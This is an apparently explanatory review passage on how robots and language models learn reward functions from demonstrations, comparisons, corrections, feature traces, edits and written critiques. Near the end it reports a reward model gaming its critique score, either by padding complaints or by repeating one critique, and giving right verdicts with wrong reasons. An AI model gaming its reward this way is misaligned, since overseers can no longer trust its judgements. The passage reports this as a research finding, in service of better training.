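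They compare two robots that receive the same number of demonstrations and ask the same number of questions, in opposite orders. The total information splits into two parts:

total = information from the demonstrations + information the answers add to it

The first part doesn't depend on the order, because the person demonstrates without prompting from the robot and would do the same thing before or after the questions. Seeing the demonstrations before choosing questions can only increase the second part, since the robot can avoid asking about things they have already made clear. Bıyık and colleagues note that the argument applies to any information the robot gets without asking. The robot should collect that information before asking questions.

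This is certain for a single question. With several questions, the proof holds only if the robot's sequence of questions is at least as good as the one it would have asked without the demonstrations. DemPref picks the best question one at a time, which, according to the same paper, does not guarantee a good sequence.

The theorem guarantees only that starting with demonstrations is no worse than the other order. In the cup example, the two orders are equally good, because comparing A with C is the best comparison whichever path the person demonstrates. The theorem also doesn't determine how many demonstrations to collect, or whether to collect any. INQUIRE makes that decision, and on the problems with demonstrations it usually stopped asking for them after one.

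Bıyık and colleagues handle reliability and cost differently from INQUIRE. DemPref has a separate β for demonstrations, so a designer who expects clumsy ones can give them less weight. It also subtracts the cost of a question from the information gain, so it can use the stopping rule described earlier. INQUIRE divides the information gain by the cost instead, so its score stays positive as long as a question would provide any information, and never falls to a level where asking isn't worthwhile.

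In simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, DemPref learned rewards more efficiently than the alternatives, including learners that used only one source or used both in other orders.

### When the person decides

Mehta and Losey let a person teach a robot arm by demonstrating the task, correcting the robot or ranking its attempts, in any order. Someone standing next to the arm may prefer this to waiting for it to choose a kind of question. In their example, a factory worker guides the arm through attaching a chair leg, later fixes the angle of the leg, and finally ranks the robot's attempts as it gets close.

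The method trains a group of neural networks on all three kinds of answer with a single loss function, as already described for corrections. The networks don't need a list of features in advance, whereas INQUIRE and DemPref assume that the designer has supplied the right ones. The robot can still ask the person to rank trajectories chosen to reduce its uncertainty. In a user study, participants preferred this robot to ones trained with other methods that combine several kinds of feedback, and its movements were closer to what they had intended.

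If people can choose how to respond, the kind of response they choose, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, is also evidence about the reward function. A person who switches the robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that no small correction would have been enough. A learner that interprets only the switch-off misses this. A robot that decides what kind of answer the person gives, as INQUIRE does, never receives this evidence.

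A third option is for the designer to fix the mixture of feedback before training. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. In its grid worlds, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. In a spacecraft-landing task, it received 32 demonstrations and 256 of each other kind. Such a learner can use every kind of feedback, but it can't reduce the amount of one kind when more of it is no longer useful.

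### Choosing where to ask as well

INQUIRE has to ask its questions from wherever the robot is. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) also lets the robot choose where to ask. The robot already knows how to do its task but not which side effects the person would object to, such as breaking a vase on the way. It learns a penalty for these side effects from several kinds of feedback, including approval, corrections, rankings of two actions and demonstrated actions.

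The robot first groups similar situations together, for example those with a vase on a carpet. After each round, it checks where the latest answers contradicted its predictions and samples more situations from those groups. It then picks one kind of feedback for the whole batch, using the score

chance of getting an answer / (remaining error × cost) + bonus for kinds it has rarely used

The remaining error is the gap between the person's answers and the robot's model after the robot last used that kind of feedback. Anand and Saisubramanian call it the information gain, but a larger value lowers the score. INQUIRE predicts how much it will learn from each question, whereas this robot tries the different kinds and returns to those that have worked well. It doesn't need a model of how the person gives each kind of feedback, but it has to use some questions to find out which kinds are useful.

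The chance of an answer matters because people may ignore a request they find tiresome, even if their answer would have been informative. The robot must be given these chances and the costs beforehand, and it treats them as the same in every situation. It also treats every answer as correct.

In four simulated tasks, the method avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. The alternatives included always asking for the kind of feedback that was easiest to give, always asking for the kind the person was most likely to give, and choosing situations at random. Avoiding side effects made the robot slower. In a city navigation task, where it had to keep off the grass, its average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew the true penalties.

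When the robot used only one kind of feedback, corrections reduced side effects with the fewest answers, but someone had to watch the robot constantly. Approval needed many more answers but became much more effective when combined with corrections. The best order of feedback depended on the task. Demonstrated actions helped more before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, and more after corrections when it was avoiding vases. This doesn't contradict the theorem about demonstrations, because here the robot chose where to ask for them.

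In the journal version, Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2025) add a user study with a physical robot and report that choosing the kind of feedback sped up learning there too.

### Preparing for the least helpful answer

Expected information gain is an average, so a question can score well even if some of its answers would leave the robot no better off. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider the worst case instead. They keep every reward that fits the feedback, without assigning probabilities to the rewards. The robot then chooses the behaviour whose largest possible loss is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. If it is too large, the robot needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

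A robot could also use this loss to choose its questions, and the cup example shows how much that can change which question it asks. Suppose the teacher never errs and the robot must commit to one path. Without asking anything, it can take path B and lose at most one point. The table shows the most it could lose after getting the least helpful answer to one question.

| Question | Least helpful answer | Hypotheses left | Largest possible loss |
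|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All three | 1 point |
| Critique of A | "Bad" | Balanced, caution only | 1 point |
| Comparison of A and C | Either | Balanced and one of the others | 1 point |
| Demonstration or free correction | Any path | One | 0 points |

The comparison of A and C had the highest average gain at β = 1, but neither answer lowers the loss the robot has to allow for. A person with balanced weights likes the two paths equally, so the robot can't rule those weights out. A demonstration always identifies the right hypothesis here, but only because each of the three hypotheses has a different best path.

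Lazzati and Metelli's measure depends on what the robot will use the reward for, so the best kind of feedback may differ between planning a route and predicting which of two routes the person prefers. Their experiment was on predicting preferences. It used six fixed pieces of feedback and did not test choosing between kinds of feedback. It also treated each piece as a hard constraint, which is risky if the teacher can make mistakes.

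## When the learner lacks the feature the teacher cares about

Suppose someone corrects the coffee robot from path A to path B on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague is sitting beside path B, so the person pushes the robot from B back to A. The robot measures only a path's length and its closeness to the laptop, so the second correction exactly reverses the first. If the robot starts with speed-only weights (1, 0) and a step size of 0.25, Monday's correction moves the weights to (0.75, 0.5) and Tuesday's moves them back to (1, 0). On Wednesday the robot therefore carries the coffee past the keyboard again, even though the colleague has gone.

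More corrections of the same kind don't fix this. A learner with a full posterior may even be worse off, because it grows more certain with each correction. If a person picks B one day and A the next, the weights that best explain those choices make the two paths tie, with length counting twice as much as closeness. As the posterior concentrates on those weights, the expected information from another comparison of A and B falls. A learner that stops when its questions are no longer worth asking would stop here, having concluded that the person hardly minds which path it takes, even though the person minded both times.

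A more flexible reward function doesn't help either. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that a fixed set of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however it combines them. A neural network that receives only length and closeness must rank A and B the same way on both days, because the inputs for each don't change.

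### One push, several explanations

A missing feature is hard to notice because a correction nearly always changes something the robot does measure. When a person drags an arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) notes that any of these changes could be the reason for the correction, and that a learner can fit the correction perfectly while attributing it to the wrong one.

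Updating one feature at a time limits mistaken updates among known features. But the rule updates the known feature that changed most, which is wrong whenever the person's real reason for the correction isn't a known feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a robot that measures only its height above the table. When a person pushes the arm to keep a mug upright, the height changes a little too. The robot treats those changes as a preference about height, and its path starts to oscillate.

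### Learning less from a correction that makes no sense

One remedy is to estimate β instead of fixing it in advance. β normally describes how reliable the person is, but here it measures how well the known features explain what the person did. The robot maintains a joint probability distribution over β and the feature weights. If no setting of the weights can explain the corrections without a low β, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete.

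The cup example shows the effect. Scale the weights of the three hypotheses to the same length, so that β means the same thing under each, and let β be 0.1, 1 or 5 with equal probability. If the robot treats each correction as a comparison, it ends up with these probabilities:

| Two corrections | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B on both days | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| A to B, then B to A | 57% | 40% | 3% |

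Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person should stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is this low. A robot that gets only occasional corrections could ignore the ones it can't explain.

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is holding the arm. For corrections, the robot therefore judges each push by its efficiency:

estimated β = number of joints / [2 × effort penalty × (size of the push² − size of the smallest equivalent push²)]

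An equivalent push would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the robot measures only height, and someone pushes the arm 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have had the same effect on height, so the difference between the squared sizes of the two pushes in the formula is 10 − 1 = 9. If the person instead pushes 3 units down and half a unit sideways, the difference is only 9.25 − 9 = 0.25, and the estimate of β is 36 times as high. The robot then multiplies the usual weight update by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the known features probably explain the push. To set that factor, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain.

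They then ran a study in which 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature it needed, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than a fixed β (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so estimating β did little harm. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not think it understood them better or did the task better. This is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a correction still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

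The estimate of β can be too high when the robot lacks the relevant feature and too low when it has it. The researchers asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, some demonstrations also stayed well clear of a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that people were teaching it to avoid the laptop. In another test, people showed the robot how to keep the cup close to the table, which it had a feature for. They lowered the arm gradually, but the formula for that feature favoured dropping straight to the table and staying there, so a single demonstration looked like noise. The robot identified the feature clearly only when it used all 12 demonstrations together. A low β can therefore mean a missing feature, a badly defined one or a clumsy teacher, and the method can't distinguish between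 them. Richer reward models make a missing feature harder to detect, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single correction.

### Asking why

Ignoring a correction protects the weights but throws away whatever the person was trying to teach. In Coactive Critiquing, the method of Teso and colleagues, the learner asks for the reason. Each round has up to five steps:

1. The learner shows the option that its current weights score highest.
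2. The user returns an improved version, and the learner stores the pair.
3. The learner checks whether any weights at all would score every improved version so far above its original.
4. If no such weights exist, it asks why the latest version is better. The user's reason becomes a new feature with a weight of zero.
5. The learner updates the weights by the difference in features, as in ordinary coactive learning.

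On Monday the check succeeds, because many weights make B better than A. On Tuesday it fails, because no weights make B better on Monday and A better on Tuesday. The robot asks why, and the person replies that someone is sitting there. Closeness to the colleague becomes the third feature, and on Tuesday it is 2 for path B and 0 for path A. With a weight of 1 on all three features, A scores −5 on both days and B scores −4 on Monday and −6 on Tuesday, so the scores fit both corrections.

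The user's reason has to be converted into a feature the learner can calculate. Teso and colleagues assume an interface that does this, such as a form for combining attributes. In their trip-planning example, "I prefer indoor activities during winter" becomes a feature that records whether a winter trip includes an indoor activity. Free-form reasons are harder to interpret, and the same problem arises with written critiques of language-model output.

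The check can also pass when it shouldn't. Suppose that on Tuesday the person had pushed B into a new path of length 4 and closeness 2 to the laptop. Weights that reward long paths fit both corrections, so the robot would not ask anything and might infer that the person prefers longer paths. A learner with 25 features can fit any 25 corrections that change those features in linearly independent ways, so it can keep a false explanation for a long time.

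A missing feature adds one term, η, to the bound on average regret:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (sum of the errors + sum of η) / (αT)

For each correction, η is the part of the true improvement that comes from features the learner lacks. It can be negative when those features count against the correction. In the example, η is 0 on Monday. On Tuesday, the correction is truly one point better but looks one point worse on the features the robot has, so η is 2. If the two days keep alternating and every correction is the best possible, the average η is 1, and the bound never falls below one point. The robot that alternated between A and B does lose one point every day. Asking for the reason that matters most removes the largest part of η.

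Teso and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated users. Each user had preferences about 50 rectangles on a 100-by-100 grid, and the learner had to find the point the user liked best. The learner started with two of the 50 rectangles as features.

| Learner | Corrections until the median loss was zero |
|---|---|
| All 50 features from the start | 11 |
| Coactive Critiquing, starting with 2 | 41, with about 30 features acquired |
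| A fixed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the features | Never reached zero |

After 18 corrections and 14 acquired features, Coactive Critiquing overtook the learner that had 80% of the features. That learner had far more information but couldn't make up for the features it lacked. Coactive Critiquing still needed almost four times as many corrections as a learner with every feature, and it also needed the user's reasons. Asking for reasons only when no weights fit the corrections worked better than asking after a random 75% of corrections and slightly worse than asking every time. It also required fewer questions than either.

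On a harder trip-planning task with 25 starting features and 92 others, the method performed about as well after the 50th correction as a learner with 60% of all the features. It acquired about 27 features by the end, while the other learner had about 75.

This rule is particularly vulnerable to noise. If the user prefers B to A one day and A to B the next for no reason, no feature can explain the contradiction. The learner never discards old corrections, so the check can keep failing and the learner can end up asking the user why after every correction. This did not happen with the simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had altered slightly at random. A more elaborate rule that estimated whether noise or a missing feature caused the failure did no better. Real people may contradict themselves more, and they may not be able to state their reasons as clearly.

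### Teaching the feature by hand

Some reasons for a correction are easier to show than to put into a formula. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called FERL. When the robot's confidence in a correction falls below a threshold, it asks for feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is absent. For closeness to a laptop, they might start directly above the keyboard and move away until the distance feels comfortable.

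The person doesn't usually have to give the feature a number, though they can rate the start and end of a trace from 0 to 10 if it doesn't run from one extreme to the other. A neural network learns to score positions from 0 to 1 so that the scores fall along each trace, using the same choice model as for comparisons:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(score of s) / (exp(score of s) + exp(score of s′))

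The traces in the experiments had 39 positions on average. Any two positions on a trace form an ordered pair, so one trace of that length gives 741 pairs and ten give 7,410. The network also learns from 90 more pairs, which indicate that all ten starting points have about the same amount of the feature, and likewise all ten end points. The robot then adds the feature to its list and goes back to the original correction to set its weight, because a trace teaches the feature but not how much the person cares about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classes traces as purely supplementary feedback.

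The alternative is to learn the whole reward from demonstrations, with a neural network that receives every position in the scene. Many different rewards will fit a few demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may also have held it upright and followed a curve, and any of these could be what the person cares about. Traces also pass through places that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space directly above the keyboard.

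The researchers compared the two approaches on a real robot arm that started with two features and lacked a third. FERL learned from up to ten traces, and the other method learned from up to ten demonstrations, which were longer, at 61 positions on average. FERL's rewards were closer to the true ones at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). They also improved steadily with more traces, while the rewards learned from demonstrations did not improve steadily with more data.

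An expert provided that data. In a separate study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The features learned from their traces were somewhat worse than an expert's, though not significantly, and much better than random ones. Rewards built on these features still beat those from expert demonstrations on the real arm. The researchers supplied the corrections that set the weights and told participants which feature to teach. A person who has just pushed a robot may have only a vague sense of what was wrong. The researchers also doubt that people could teach something as abstract as comfort this way.

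The 2022 journal version extends FERL to robots that start with no features. It usually did better than learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A feature trace can be ambiguous in the same way as a push. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other, so the trace doesn't show which object mattered. Ngui and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by having the robot replay the same path while the person edits a virtual copy of the scene, sliding the laptop away until the path becomes acceptable. The length of the path and the posture of the arm stay the same, so only the object that moved can explain the edit.

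Their system, FERRET, learns from both kinds of trace. One version describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, along with attributes such as whether it is open or fragile. Moving the laptop left then changes the learner's input in the same way as moving the hand right. Another version is a graph network, which learns the relations between objects itself. The researchers compared both with FERL's original network.

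| Task | After moving the robot | After moving the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Every model learned it, though one graph network needed more data | Relative positions worked; the graph networks avoided too wide an area; FERL learned only a small area above the laptop |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model could tell which object mattered | Relative positions came close to the truth; the graph networks again avoided too wide an area; FERL failed to link the feature to the laptop |

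The second row is the best evidence for scene edits, which resolved an ambiguity that robot traces did not, however many were used. In a third task, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph networks did best at ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed, but this task used only robot traces, so the result supports including object attributes, not editing scenes.

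Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves. They have not yet studied whether other people would find it natural to correct a robot by moving objects, or whether those people's edits would be as clean. Edits can also be ambiguous, because moving a laptop away from the arm may move it away from other objects on the table too.

### Telling the teacher what is unclear

Sometimes the robot already measures the right feature, but the person's teaching reveals little about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β:

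P(demonstration | w) ∝ exp(sum over features of β × weight × feature value)

If β is zero for distance to the laptop, every weight for that feature fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot can't distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop from one who does but was busy keeping the cup upright.

The robot looks for neglected features by checking how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup is almost perfectly upright in all ten demonstrations but its distance from the laptop is different every time, the person was probably attending only to the angle. What counts as a large variation depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who pursue different combinations of features and record the variation in each case. The robot then picks the set of neglected features that best matches what it has seen. Features that probably don't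 matter, such as distance to an apple, also vary a lot, so a language model filters them out. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

In simulation, this recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. In a study with a real arm, 12 people each gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, under three conditions:

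| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Reward is measured relative to the full range among the test trajectories, so naming the feature raised it by about 2% of that range. The difference from the other two conditions was significant, but much of it came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. That comparison is a slightly unfair test of the explanations, because a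 robot that hasn't told people which feature to focus on has no reason to assume they focused on it.

Naming a feature can also be too vague. When the robot reported uncertainty about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far from the laptop as they could. These demonstrations changed the feature's weight in opposite directions.

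In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. As described earlier, the robot resets its beliefs about the neglected features and can name them to the person. It also assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Across 20 simulated cases, each with one or two neglected features, the reset improved on standard active learning by an average of 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a single case, where a robot carrying a utensil had learned little about its distance from a person or about pointing the utensil at them. The method performed somewhat worse when it misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, because it then discarded correct information.

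In the user study, people answered ten comparisons for each of two neglected features. The reset and the explanations improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and using both improved it most. Explanations also lowered the workload score from about 25 to 17 out of 100, although participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant said it was hard to know how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

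In simulation, by contrast, performance with explanations but no reset levelled off below that of standard active learning. The simulated teacher ignored every feature except the named one. Real people probably kept the other goals in mind, which may be why the explanations worked better with them.

The researchers compared these workload scores with those for the guided demonstrations in the earlier study. Comparisons were much less physically demanding, scoring 3.8 against 31.7. Their overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference was not significant and mostly disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. Answering comparisons saves people from moving a heavy arm, but there is little evidence that it takes less thought.

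## Edits and written critiques

A comparison is easy to give, but it doesn't show why the person made it. Someone who picks path B over path A may want the robot to stay farther from a laptop or may just like wide turns. If the same person sees only path A and says "stay farther from the laptop", the robot learns both how to change the path and which feature the person had in mind. A written critique can add a feature the robot lacks, as in Coactive Critiquing, or provide evidence about the weights of features it already has.

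### What a remark implies

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), the robot shows a person one trajectory, and the person says how to improve it in one respect. Before this, the robot learns what such remarks mean from pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence such as "move faster" that describes how the second differs from the first. Nobody has to judge which trajectory in a pair is better. A neural network learns to represent trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a trajectory gives roughly the numbers for a faster one. When a user makes a remark, the robot adds the remark's numbers to those for the trajectory it just showed to get the numbers for an imaginary, improved trajectory.

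The robot then trains its reward function with two losses:

explicit loss = −log P(the trajectory changed as the user asked beats the one shown)

implicit loss = −average of log P(the trajectory changed as the user asked beats one changed by a different remark)

Both probabilities come from the usual noisy-choice formula. The implicit loss is there because the user mentioned the laptop when they could have mentioned speed or height, so the laptop change was probably the most valuable.

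In the cup example, suppose the only other possible remark is "take a shorter path", and each remark would improve its feature by one unit. With β = 1, "stay farther from the laptop" gives these probabilities:

| What the robot infers from the remark | H1, speed only | H2, balanced | H3, caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed path is better than the one shown | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| It is also better than a shorter path would be | 13% | 35% | 52% |

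Moving away from the laptop gains one point under both balanced weights and caution alone, so the explicit loss can't distinguish them. The implicit loss separates them because someone with balanced weights would have been just as likely to ask for a shorter path.

Adding the losses slightly overcounts the evidence, since both come from one remark. If the robot treated the remark as a single choice among three options, the probabilities would be 18% for leaving the path alone, 35% for moving it away and 48% for shortening it. The implicit loss can also mislead the robot if the person mentioned whatever was easiest to put into words.

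### Remarks against comparisons

In simulations of one robot arm picking up a cube and another pressing a button, the reward improved faster with remarks than with comparisons, and using both losses worked better than using either alone. The simulated teacher tended to mention the feature whose change would increase the reward most, which is what the implicit loss assumes, so this test favoured the method.

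The researchers also tried using each remark only to pick the next trajectory, without learning a reward. The trajectories improved but never matched the best ones, because the robot did not retain earlier remarks and could cycle through the same trajectories.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each answered 20 queries with remarks and 20 with comparisons. Remarks took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, because people had to watch only one trajectory. Remarks also had 23.9% higher survey scores on average, though comparisons did better on convenience. Over the 20 queries, people rated the behaviour learned from remarks significantly higher (p < 0.05).

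| Satisfactory aspect | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 people | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

These figures don't include the 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences, many of them written by a language model, that the robot needed before anyone could teach it. One such dataset can serve many users, but the robot can only understand remarks about objects that appear in the dataset.

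*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses trajectories by expected information gain, rather than at random as in the 2024 study. To predict the user's remarks, the robot assumes that a remark is more likely the better it points from the trajectory shown towards the user's ideal one. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the trajectory's features, and that the weights and features are both vectors of length one. The ideal trajectory's features then equal the weights, so the robot doesn't have to plan a best trajectory for every hypothesis about the reward, which made ARC so slow. This shortcut could fail if no possible trajectory has the mix of features the user would like best.

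In simulation, chosen queries improved the reward faster than random ones. Ten more people then tried both with the real arm. Their survey scores were 8.31% higher on average with chosen queries, but their ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly between the two. The robot had only 32 trajectories to show and asked 20 questions, so random and chosen queries overlapped heavily.

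Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a large language model to interpret remarks. Their framework, MAPLE, uses the model to estimate probabilities over preference functions from both remarks and comparisons, then selects further questions to reduce the uncertainty.

### Three ways to use an edit

People who use a language model to draft an email often fix the draft before sending it. Each fix is a correction that requires no extra query, because the user needed the email anyway. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a model on records of such edits. Each record contains the request, the model's draft and the user's final version.

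| Use of the edit | What the learner does | What an unedited draft adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | Learns to write the final version | Another example to copy | Partial edits leave an error that more data can't remove |
| Preference | Learns to favour the final version over the draft | Nothing, because the two texts are the same | The pairs must cover the kinds of text the model might write |
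| Cost | Predicts how much users will change a draft, then learns to write drafts with a low predicted cost | A cost of zero | Works best if costs are easy to predict and the model already writes some good drafts |

The same choice between imitation and preference arises when a person pushes a robot from A to B. The push may mean "B is what I want", which the robot can imitate, or only "B is better than A", which is a preference. To learn from preferences, the researchers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains the language model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model.

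The theory behind the first two uses assumes that users edit according to a balance equation:

P(user changes draft 1 into draft 2) / P(user changes draft 2 into draft 1) = P(ideal model writes draft 2) / P(ideal model writes draft 1)

It also assumes that a user editing any draft has at least a small chance of producing the best possible text in a single edit. Under these assumptions, each round of editing brings the texts closer to what the ideal model would write.

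For example, suppose the current model always writes long emails, while the ideal model would write a brief one 80% of the time. The user must then be four times as likely to shorten a long email as to lengthen a brief one, say 40% and 10%. A model that imitates the edits will learn to write brief emails 40% of the time, however many edits it is trained on. A preference learner may instead overshoot 80% because every edited pair in its data favours the brief version, which is the coverage problem in the table.

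The result for costs doesn't need the balance equation. But all three results define the ideal model by how little users change its drafts, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A draft that a user sends without reading therefore counts as perfect.

### Fewer edits from a simulated user

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preferences on summaries and emails, but not the cost method, because it was too hard to implement. A language model played the user and edited drafts to fit hidden preferences, such as bullet points and brevity. A "strong" user applied all the preferences relevant to a text, while a "weak" user applied only some of them each time.

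The table shows the average amount of editing in 200 later tasks, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better. The user in these tasks was always strong. The column headings give the kind of user who produced the training data.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
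| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation barely helped with summaries when the training edits were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO worked better with partial edits, but it did worse than no training when trained on a strong user's edits to summaries. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repeats.

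The last method trains all three models and selects one to write each draft, favouring those whose drafts have needed the least editing. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it was never more than 0.159 behind the best method in any column, the smallest worst-case gap of any method. Adding the losses had a worst-case gap of 0.161, almost as small, and did better in three of the four columns. The pattern was similar when a different language model simulated the user in the later tasks.

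These gains are in the quality of the drafts. Every method learned from the same 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. No people made these edits, and the researchers did not test how few would have been enough. Someone who edits ten emails a day would need almost three years to produce 10,000, so personalising a model this way probably requires either a method that works with far less data or edits pooled from people with similar tastes.

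### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A written critique can also help train the reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers to the same request, writes a critique of them and then gives a verdict on which is better. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matches a person's. Because there are only two verdicts, a model can be right half the time by guessing.

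Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task. In one of their examples, a person prefers an answer about the French Revolution because the other answer contains historical errors. The reward model picks the same answer, but its critique describes both as factually correct and praises the structure of the chosen answer.

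The researchers therefore give the model a bonus if its main arguments match those in a person's critique. Another language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques, leaving out minor complaints, and calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's arguments that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's arguments that the model found. If the person makes three points and the model makes four, two of which match, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Any score above 0.5 earns the bonus.

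| Verdict | Critique | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | 0 |
| Right | F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right | F1 above 0.5 | 1 plus a bonus of up to 1, which the designer sets |

Before choosing this score, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 model critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini's judgments matched their labels 86% of the time when it compared the critiques' main arguments with a human critique, but only 49% of the time when it had no human critique for comparison.

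The model could still exploit the scoring. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it wrote long lists of complaints, which matched more of the person's points. With F1, it eventually repeated the same critique, so they told the scorer to check for repetition. A valid point that the person didn't mention also lowers precision, which may make the model less likely to point out things people miss.

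### How much the critiques add

To measure the gain, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the critique bonus and another without it, using the same data and settings.

| Test | Verdicts only | Verdicts and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on seven sets of preference judgements | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Head-to-head wins after training a chatbot with each reward model (8.3% ties) | 39.4% | 52.3% |
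| Maths problems solved after revision guided by critiques | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| Programming problems solved after revision guided by critiques | 82.3% | 87.2% |

The accuracy gain is 1.9 percentage points. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the version with critiques, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but that version's seven individual scores average 63.4%. Critiques seem to help more when something depends on their content, as in revising programs, although AI judges determined the number of wins.

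A simpler kind of reward model, which only scores each answer, did better than both at this size. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, though it had a different base model and training data. Critique-writing models improved much more with size, and a 32-billion-parameter version trained with critiques reached 73.0%.

Both 7-billion-parameter models learned from the same number of human verdicts, and one also learned from human critiques. This experiment, too, shows gains in quality, but it leaves open whether a model that learns from critiques could do as well with fewer verdicts.

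### A model in place of missing critiques

Few datasets contain written critiques because critiques are expensive to collect. Wang and colleagues therefore train another model, MetaRM, on the examples that have human critiques. For the rest, MetaRM supplies the bonus by predicting the reward a critique would have earned if a human critique had been available.

To test this, they randomly split one dataset in half and used the human critiques from only one half. With MetaRM in place of the missing critiques, the reward model did about as well as one trained on all the human critiques. This halved the number of human critiques needed, though people still had to give every verdict.

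MetaRM has to keep learning during training, because the reward model's critiques change and a frozen MetaRM becomes less accurate. Averaged over the seven sets of judgements, the results for two base models were:

| Bonus on examples without human critiques | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| From a frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
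| From a MetaRM that keeps learning | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed did even worse than giving no bonus at all, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards.

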